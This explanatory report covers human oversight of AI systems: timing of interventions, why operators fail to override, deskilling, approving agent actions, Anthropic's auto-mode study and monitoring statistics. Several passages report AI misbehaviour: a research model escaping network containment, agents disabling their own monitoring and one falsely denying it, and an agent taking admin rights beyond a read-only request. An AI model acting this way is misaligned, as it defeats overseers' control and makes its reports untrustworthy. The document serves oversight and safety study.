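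A manager who expects a backlog if faulty software is stopped may leave it running, and may even be right to do so, since the delay could do more harm than the errors. The office can avoid this dilemma by deciding in advance which claims to handle first, who can help with the backlog and when to make provisional payments. It can also ask the provider for a way to stop only part of the system, such as switching off recommendations to refuse claims while approvals continue.

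### The time available

An intervention prevents harm only if it is complete before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time until harm

The first of these times starts when the wrong output appears, and each later one starts when the previous step ends. Clicking "override" is usually the shortest step.

Suppose the benefits software wrongly recommends ending someone's benefit, the caseworker accepts this, and payments are due to stop after two weeks. The letter reaches the claimant on day 3, and she phones to complain on day 5. A caseworker takes up her complaint on day 8, finds the mistake and corrects it on day 9. The payment system takes three days to process the change, so the correction takes effect on day 12, two days before payments are due to stop.

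If the complaints queue grows by three days, the correction arrives on day 15, and the claimant misses a payment even though she objected promptly and the caseworker decided correctly. The office could hire more people, or it could continue payment automatically whenever a claimant objects, so that her ability to pay her rent doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

In driving, the same calculation leaves very little time. Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, fails to react to a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 14 metres, so the person supervising the car must press the pedal within the first 26 metres. That gives her about 1.9 seconds to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and act. She might manage it if she is watching the road, but probably not if she is looking elsewhere.

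In automated trading, the harm from faulty software starts immediately and grows. If the software loses €5,000 a second and a trader needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the firm loses €150,000. Training can't realistically cut her response time to a second or two.

Where people cannot act in time, the owner can set limits in advance, such as a maximum speed for the car or a maximum size for each order, and can also install an automatic cut-off. A cut-off that halts trading at a loss of €10,000 would act after two seconds in this example, and the trader could then investigate without time pressure. The EDPS similarly argues that systems need safeguards that keep them from operating beyond their limits, and that it isn't enough for operators to know those limits.

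But a cut-off needs a measurement to trigger it. Trading losses appear at once, while a wrong refusal looks like any other refusal until someone checks it. If the benefits office let the software end payments on the same day, no obvious measurement could trigger a cut-off, and no claimant could object in time. The office would have to restore the delay or not let the software end payments at all. For the same reason, an owner may require approval before an AI agent deletes files or sends messages.

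### A stop with a stated time

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company controls its most capable models from training to public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central stop system for its research infrastructure, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system lets OpenAI, as the owner, stop its own research work, but does not give customers a way to stop a model.

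Other owners can still learn from the stop's design. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the release, the stop acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into an individual program. The 35-second delay occurs because the infrastructure temporarily stores the result of its check on whether a job is allowed to run. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. The benefits office could apply the same principle by blocking the queue of outgoing decisions instead of only closing the caseworkers' screens.

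The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the timing condition. The other parts can take much longer, as they did on 20 September 2026, when a research model got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

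Up to 2 hours and 48 minutes passed between the model's first contact and the stop. A 35-second stop would have removed nearly all of that delay if most of it came from finding a way to stop the job, but would have made little difference if people spent the time working out whether they needed to stop it. An owner should therefore measure the whole sequence, from first contact to stop, in a stop drill.

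OpenAI also designed Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself fails. That is a good default for research, where a halted job usually wastes only time and money, but it would be a bad one for an insulin pump, because the patient still needs insulin, or for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A safe state for the pump might be a fixed basic dose with an alarm, and for the car a slow move to the hard shoulder. Stopping output also doesn't reverse messages already sent or changes already made to files, so someone has to do that separately.

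### Mistaken assumptions about the people in charge

Even with a working switch and enough time, people often don't intervene. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a real case:

| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will operate under the expected conditions | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
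| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
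| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used for grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have adequate means to override | Polish employment advisers had little time, training or guidance for overriding the profiling algorithm |
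| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology gave unsafe advice that many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of partner violence |
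| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded the number of debt notices, not their accuracy |

Some of the cases support the list better than others. The Ofqual group was an outside adviser, so its lack of power is weak evidence about operators who have formal authority but are afraid to use it. The Polish offices described earlier are a better example of that problem. An owner can still use the list by asking what evidence shows that each assumption holds in their own office.

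### Why formal power goes unused

The simplest reason people don't override a system is workload. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A caseworker with two minutes per claim can accept a recommendation in seconds, but to override it she must read documents and record a new decision. Each override makes her look slower if her manager counts completed claims.

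Having to justify overrides adds to this. At the rates used earlier, the benefits office's caseworkers reject 61 recommendations a day. If each rejection required a ten-minute report, the reports would take more than ten of the team's 35 working hours each day, and the caseworkers would soon learn to reject fewer recommendations.

The office still needs to know why people override recommendations, because their reasons can reveal faults in the software. It could ask for a one-click reason, with an optional comment, for overrides and for a random sample of accepted recommendations, so that people can't count on avoiding the question by accepting.

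Fear of blame is harder to remove. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because it could later turn out to have been right. If a missed error does four times as much harm to claimants as a wrong override, a caseworker who wanted to minimise harm would reject any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, because at 20% the expected harm is the same either way (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). But if she must answer personally for a wrong override, while everyone treats a wrong acceptance as the software's mistake, she may wait until she is almost certain. Managers can make the blame more even by judging an override on what she knew at the time, and by treating a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless override.

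Loyalty to the employer can also affect how people use their power to override a system. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. One AI system was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving them more authority would not have been enough, because many would have used it to do what they thought the company wanted.

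Sometimes nobody is sure whose job it is to intervene. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread between the two. Each could assume the other was checking. An owner can prevent this by naming one person for each kind of intervention, with a deputy for absences. For example, a caseworker might be allowed to override any recommendation, and a team leader to stop the software for a whole category of claims without first asking management.

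A low override rate is hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may have agreed with it. To find out, an auditor could have officers record their own assessment of some cases before they see the system's. If the two assessments matched in 80% of those cases, and officers followed the system in 95% of the others, that would suggest seeing the recommendation changed their decision in about 15% of cases. The auditor would then have to check whether those changes were improvements, because underestimating the risk could leave a victim without protection.

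### The moral crumple zone

People who could not realistically have intervened may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She calls it a *moral crumple zone* when people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over what the system did. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and this protects the technology and, in practice, the organisation behind it.

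*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column on Elish's idea, puts the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the Uber safety driver in this position. The Uber case is the most difficult, because the driver was distracted when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that her distraction kept her from acting in time. But the EDPS reports that the NTSB also found that Uber's design did not do enough to make sure the driver was supervising the car.

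Under Elish's concept, the driver can still be partly at fault. She could have put her phone away, but Uber could have foreseen that someone with nothing to do for hours would stop paying attention. A useful test is whether a competent replacement in the same position would probably have failed too. If so, disciplining the individual leaves the next person in the same danger.

The benefits office would create a moral crumple zone if it gave a caseworker two minutes per claim, discouraged overrides and printed her name on every refusal. If a wrong refusal reached the newspapers, the office could truthfully say that a trained employee had approved it. To avoid this, the office should compare what it holds her responsible for with what she can see, change and do in the time available. If her responsibility exceeds her control, it has to give her more control or move the responsibility to whoever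 set the limits. It should put the result in writing so that nobody can redefine her job after something goes wrong.

The office should also keep a record of what the screen showed, how many cases were waiting and which interventions were available. An investigator can use this record to look for causes other than a mistake by the last person who clicked. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking not only why the controller missed it, but also why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts and why the procedures didn't help.

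### Keeping the ability to take over

Taking over from a machine requires skills that people may lose when the machine does most of the work. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. It says the pilots failed to respond effectively partly because they relied on automated systems that they did not understand well enough, which left them poorly equipped to fly manually when those systems failed. More experience with a working autopilot would not have given them practice in flying manually.

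A Polish study suggests that something similar can happen in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then carried out some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

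That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI use caused the drop, then in about 6 of every 100 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would have found before.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres performed far more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI's markers were missing, which they might correct more quickly than a real loss of skill. The result is a good reason to check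 for deskilling elsewhere, but it does not establish how often deskilling happens or how long it lasts.

Owners can guard against both possibilities by having people regularly work without the system. In the benefits office, each caseworker could assess two claims a day before seeing any recommendation. At ten minutes per claim, this would take 20 minutes of a seven-hour day. New staff would need more practice, because they have never learned to do the job without the software. The practice should include difficult claims, since a caseworker is most likely to face those alone when the software fails.

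## Approving the actions of AI agents

When a caseworker reviews a recommendation, she judges a single output, and nothing happens to the claim until she decides. Overseeing an AI agent is different because one task can involve many actions. If she asks an agent to clear up duplicate claims left over from an old database, it might take 60 actions to search the records, compare names and addresses, merge files, delete the spare copies and write to the claimants. Most of these actions are harmless, such as opening a file, but she can't unsend a letter, and a deleted record may be impossible to recover.

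The actions also build on one another. If the agent starts by treating any two claims with the same name and address as duplicates, it will merge the claims of a father and son who share a name and a flat. Every later step follows from that rule. When the agent then asks the caseworker to approve deleting one spare record, the request looks just like the forty sensible requests before it.

Even a reliable agent will often make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If a task takes 60 actions and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

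*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes the demands that approving an agent's actions places on users, who must supervise the agent while trying to do their own work. To judge a step properly, they must keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, while it produces text and actions faster than they can read.

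### What the user sees

An owner can control an agent before it starts, at each step, or after it has finished:

| Form of control | What the user sees | What she can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One action, just before it runs | Approve or reject it, and often choose "don't ask again" | She approves out of habit, or can't tell how the action fits into the task |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Approve, reject or edit them | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan omits the harmful detail |
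| Limits set in advance | Nothing, until the agent reaches a limit | Decide beforehand which data, tools and amounts the agent may use | The limits are too wide, or exist only as written instructions |
| Review after the fact | The finished work, a list of changes or a log | Accept, correct or undo the result | The harm has already happened |

Many people loosen permission prompts, which seem to offer the tightest control because the agent must request approval for an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python script allows almost anything, including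 deleting files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

A plan shows the user more of the context. If the caseworker reads "merge claims with the same name and address", she can object that relatives may share both, which prevents all the wrong merges at once. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts, since a plain yes or no is often too crude. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone who has approved a plan still needs to find out when the agent departs from it.

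Limits set in advance can prevent harmful actions without anyone watching. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, preferably by enforcing these limits technically rather than through instructions. If the agent's account can't delete records, the caseworker doesn't need to catch a wrong deletion.

Review after the fact suits work that people can still undo. OpenAI's developer documentation *Misalignment monitoring* warns that monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. The user then has to compare the agent's actions with what she intended and review any changes.

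An owner can avoid much of this problem by having someone review the agent's finished work before it takes effect. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages, then engineers review the finished changes. The benefits office could have its agent merge claims in a copy of the database. The caseworker would then see a list of proposed merges, with both dates of birth side by side, before anything changed in the real database.

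### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to permission prompts.

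Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

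The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from those numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

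Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. People might do better if auto mode passed them only a few doubtful commands, but the experiment didn't test that.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest measurement so far of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 prompts quickly, rather than fatigue.

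If these rates applied to the agent with 60 actions, a caseworker who approved every step would reduce the chance of at least one uncaught mistake from 45% to about 41%. The automated check would reduce it to about 6%. Real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands, so both figures are probably too optimistic.

Data from normal use suggest a similar problem. People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are safe. The plan rejections show that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they have something substantial to judge, but not that they catch more dangers, since users may reject a plan only because they wanted the work done another way.

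### How far the result applies to people's own work

With over a thousand testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way with their own files.

They may well be more careful than the testers, who had nothing at stake. The caseworker knows which records matter and will have to explain any loss to the claimants.

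But the testers were probably more alert than ordinary users, because they knew they were under evaluation and the planted command was clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful action usually resembles the steps around it, as the request to delete the son's claim did. Dangerous actions are also rarer in daily use than one per session, which makes them harder to catch.

Anthropic reports catch rates but not false alarm rates, so the 89% doesn't show how much harmless work the check blocks. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. This figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that the check works without slowing down legitimate tasks.

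In a second analysis, Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

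This partly answers the objection that the testers had nothing at stake, but it isn't an experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the agent and users get more work out of it in auto mode. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. An owner should no longer count a stream of permission prompts as a serious safeguard. This conclusion doesn't extend to human oversight in general, because the study didn't measure how well people catch dangerous steps when they review a plan or have time to consider a single decision.

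It also did not cover office work. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for the same kinds of subscriber, but its figures cover only coding. A system owner should check which mode its staff are using, since the mode may have changed without anyone in the organisation deciding to change it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison comments on the study and agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For the benefits office, that would mean removing the agent's right to delete records before deciding who approves deletions.

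### Take people out of the routine, or support them in it?

Anthropic deals with approval fatigue by moving routine checks to software. An owner taking this approach would switch on the automated check and list actions that it must never allow. Staff would approve plans and examine the few steps that could do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and acknowledges that auto mode, its version of the automated check, does not eliminate risk. Users and their organisations still have to deal with whatever the check misses.

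Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi believe there is a more basic problem than the number of prompts: "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly watches and approves gradually loses track of what the agent is doing, and loses skill at the work itself. They add that developers may make this worse if they train agents on user approval, because tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim.

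One proposal is for owners to organise the work around the limits of human attention. A benefits office, for example, would limit how long anyone supervises an agent, enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks with and without AI, and drop targets that reward only the amount of work done. It would also plant known errors in the agent's work and give an overseer a break or more training if she missed them. Developers would build in pauses at important moments, for example to ask the user what she is assuming when she approves an action. They would also group related actions so that she could judge them together.

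The evidence for this diagnosis is uneven. Anthropic's figures for long sessions support the claim about attention. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests mostly on other uses of automation and on users' own accounts, and the results of the colonoscopy study described earlier could have other explanations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the task is still running. That difference is real, but people may still learn where agents tend to go wrong.

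Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend automated checks, and limits that save the user's attention for decisions that need human judgment. The disagreement is about whether someone who has been spared the routine steps will be ready for the important ones. For example, after repeated blocks, auto mode falls back to having the user approve actions by hand, in a session that is going badly and that she may not have followed. She will be less tired than someone who has clicked through 50 prompts, but she'll know less about what has happened. Anthropic's figures don't measure how well people decide at that point.

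Owners can act before this question is answered. A catch rate of 13.6% is too low to justify keeping people on routine approvals when a much better check is available. The time saved by taking people off these approvals should go into the decisions that remain, where the support proposed by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would be most useful. If auto mode hands a session back to the caseworker, for example, she should be able to stop the task and read a record of what the agent has done before she approves anything else.

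They also recommend that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved, but this is difficult to apply to agents. A person who has given her own work to an agent always benefits, because approval gets the work done. For the most serious actions, the owner therefore needs a second person to review them. For example, a colleague who doesn't have to finish the clean-up by Friday is better placed to question the deletion of 40 records.

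### Government guidance on agents

Two governments have published guidance that helps decide which agent actions need a person's approval. On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the federal government on technology, announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. Singapore's framework, which covers organisations more generally, reached version 1.5 in May.

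The Australian addendum allows people to be in the loop or on the loop. Either way, the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's behaviour and decisions, including decisions the agent made on its own over many steps. People must be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

Agencies must also restrict each agent to the information and tools it needs, and prevent it from granting itself further access. The Digital Transformation Agency advises them to keep approvals for tools that can have a large impact, and to build those approvals into the workflow so that agents cannot bypass them.

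For agents that act by default while people monitor them, the Digital Transformation Agency relies on auditable logs of the system's reasoning. These logs can help a reviewer find the step where a task went wrong. But as the section on explanations showed, the reasons models give often leave out what influenced the models' behaviour. The office should therefore keep a separate record of the agent's actions and check the agent's account against it.

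IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails. At the fourth, a person merely observes and may audit the work later. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

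It recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. Users may add their own thresholds, such as a purchase amount above which the agent needs approval. In the benefits office, the agent could open and compare files without approval. It would need approval for its merging rule, the final list of deletions and the letters, and it would have to stop if it found far more duplicates than expected.

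IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear. A long log and a bare "delete record 4127?" are both hard to judge. A better request would read "delete 1 of 2 claims; names match, dates of birth differ; this cannot be undone". For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that people give a written reason before they approve or reject. This adds the same work to both decisions, unlike a report required only for overrides.

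Both governments agree that responsibility stays with people. IMDA holds accountable the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them. This prevents an office from blaming the software, but the office could still blame the wrong person. If a caseworker is named as accountable for 60 actions that an automated check approved on her behalf, she is in a moral crumple zone. A fairer division would make her answerable for the task she set and the steps she approved with enough time and information. The manager who chose the agent's access rights and relied on the automated check would answer for those choices, and the provider would answer for defects in the check.

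### Making the scope of an approval explicit

People usually approve something specific, but an agent may apply the approval more widely. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two examples that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, a user told an agent not to send messages during a search, and the agent later treated this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic security alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

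Both users had given routine instructions that made sense for the task, and neither had approved weaker monitoring. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on too hard with its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is a further reason not to accept an agent's report as proof that it stayed within its instructions.

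Clear wording would have helped in the first case, where the user could have limited the ban on messages to that one search. But clear wording isn't always enough. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check detected the mismatch and stopped the agent. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to remember better.

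An approval should therefore state which actions it covers, on which records and until when, and what must not change. The caseworker might write: "Merge the 40 pairs on this list by Friday. Do not delete records, send letters or change any alerts or logs. Ask me about any pair whose dates of birth differ." The office should enforce as much of this as it can through the agent's account, which would have no permission to delete records or change alerts and would expire on Friday. If the database also blocks merges of claims with different dates of birth, the father's and son's claims will stay separate even if the agent has lost the instruction.

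## How owners monitor a system in use

A caseworker who overrides a recommendation or approves an agent's plan is dealing with one case, and some faults don't show up in any single case. If the software's error rate doubled, about eight of the 200 recommendations she reviews each day would be wrong instead of four. She would probably not notice, because she misses some errors and because the number varies from day to day. Even at the old rate, eight or more would be wrong on about one day in twenty. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, few participants realised that the system was failing, even when all its advice was wrong.

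Monitoring combines the cases. The office handles 5,000 recommendations in a five-day week. About 100 of them are wrong at the old rate and 200 at the doubled rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Totals can also show whether errors are concentrated in one group, but only if the office breaks them down by group. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 claims come from self-employed people, and an update raises their error rate from 2% to 12%. Each caseworker sees ten of these claims a day, about one of them wrong, and could miss the change. The office could miss it too, because the overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%, unless it calculates a separate rate for self-employed people.

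Slow decline is harder to see. If an error rate of 2% rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, it doubles in 20 weeks, although no week looks much worse than the one before. The office should compare each week with a fixed baseline, such as the first months of use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists baselines and thresholds for action among the gaps in current practice. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

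### Where the figures come from

An owner has five main sources of information about a system in use:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Volumes, times, software versions, overrides, changes in the incoming data | Whether an output was right |
| Sampled re-checks | The error rate, including errors that nobody noticed | Very rare errors, and mistakes the second reviewer also makes |
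| Reports from users | New or strange kinds of error, soon after they appear | Errors that users don't notice or don't bother to report |
| Complaints and appeals | Mistakes that only the claimant could recognise | Wrong approvals, and wrong refusals that people accept |
| Later outcomes | Whether a decision proved right, for example when the year's tax records arrive | Recent errors, and often what happened to people whose claims the office refused |

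Only re-checks of a random sample measure the current error rate directly. Whoever does them should decide each claim from the documents before seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. Otherwise the software may mislead her the same way it misled the caseworker.

Reports and complaints come from an unrepresentative group. Participants in the NIST workshops expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that the software makes fewer wrong refusals, or that the office has made the appeal form harder to find.

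Logs are cheap to keep and cover every case, but they often leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log entry that reads "approved, 14:32" doesn't show whether the caseworker opened the pay slip. When an AI agent does the work, the office may have to combine records from the agent, the database and the mail system. If a caseworker uses a chatbot on her own phone, the office has no log of it.

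### What owners and providers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires owners of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. This duty is only as specific as the instructions, so if the manual just says "monitor performance regularly", the office has to work out for itself what to measure. Before buying the software, the office should ask the provider what error rate to expect, for which groups of claimants, and what rate should cause concern.

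Owners must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for the benefits office, since a claimant's appeal may still be open after a year. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the office may not control the logs, so it should secure access to them in the contract. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the provider to build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

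Providers have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 72* to systematically collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform, and to evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so providers should arguably also check whether people can still oversee the system effectively.

A provider can see patterns across its customers that no single owner can. If the software misreads one wage slip a week from a particular payroll program, the benefits office will take each mistake for a one-off. A provider with 100 such customers could see the same mistake 100 times a week. But the provider needs data to do this, and Article 72 allows owners to supply it but does not require them to. If one office corrects its errors without reporting them, the other 99 have to find the fault themselves.

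*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives some benefits offices more time to comply after the December 2027 start date. Public authorities and their providers have until 2 August 2030 if the software is already in use by the start date and its design does not change significantly.

The start date of Article 72 is less clear, because the Omnibus postponed a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the duty as applying to providers of Annex I systems since 2 August 2026. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so authorities probably can't enforce Article 72 yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. Guidance on the duties of providers and owners was also still to come in May 2026, according to the European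 Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

Australian federal agencies have more detailed instructions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* requires them to monitor performance and drift against predefined metrics, and to monitor how well people and the system work together, including whether the oversight measures are effective. The accompanying notes suggest interviewing users and watching them work, which can reveal more than a cheap survey, and looking for groups who are missing from the data. For instance, a count of wrong refusals would not include people who gave up on the online form.

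The standard only recommends that agencies define their alerts, including the thresholds, the levels of severity and who receives them. It would make more sense to require this too, because measuring drift does little good if nobody is assigned to check the results. The EU AI Act does oblige owners to act on risks they identify, but Article 26 mentions monitoring only the system's operation, not the performance of the people who oversee it.

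### How many claims to re-check

If a share p of the software's recommendations is wrong, the chance that n random re-checks include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the benefits office the error rate, p, is 2%, so 149 re-checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The number of re-checks needed for that chance is roughly three divided by the error rate, so an error rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

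If the office finds no errors in 149 random re-checks, the error rate is probably below 2%, because a rate of 2% or higher would produce an error-free sample of that size less than 5% of the time. Finding one error is less informative, since the office already knows that the software makes mistakes.

To notice when the software is getting worse, the office needs to count errors regularly and set a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose it re-checks 200 recommendations a day and raises an alarm at 10 errors. At the normal error rate of 2%, the office expects 4 errors a day, and the count will reach 10 by chance about once in six months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the office expects 8 errors a day, which is still below the threshold. The alarm then goes off on roughly 28% of days, so the office takes three to four days on average to detect the change, while the software makes about 20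 extra mistakes a day.

A lower threshold works faster but causes more false alarms, whereas a weekly total reduces the effect of daily chance:

| Alarm rule | False alarms while the error rate is 2% | Chance of detecting a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in a day's 200 re-checks | About one in six months | 28% each day, 81% within five days |
| 8 errors in a day's 200 re-checks | About one a month | 55% each day, 98% within five days |
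| 30 errors in a week's 1,000 re-checks | About one a year | 96% at the end of the first full week |

The weekly rule is better than the 10-error rule at detecting a moderate, lasting rise, but the office has to wait until Friday for the result. If a faulty update pushed the error rate to 10%, either daily rule would almost certainly detect it the same day. The office could use the weekly rule together with one of the daily rules.

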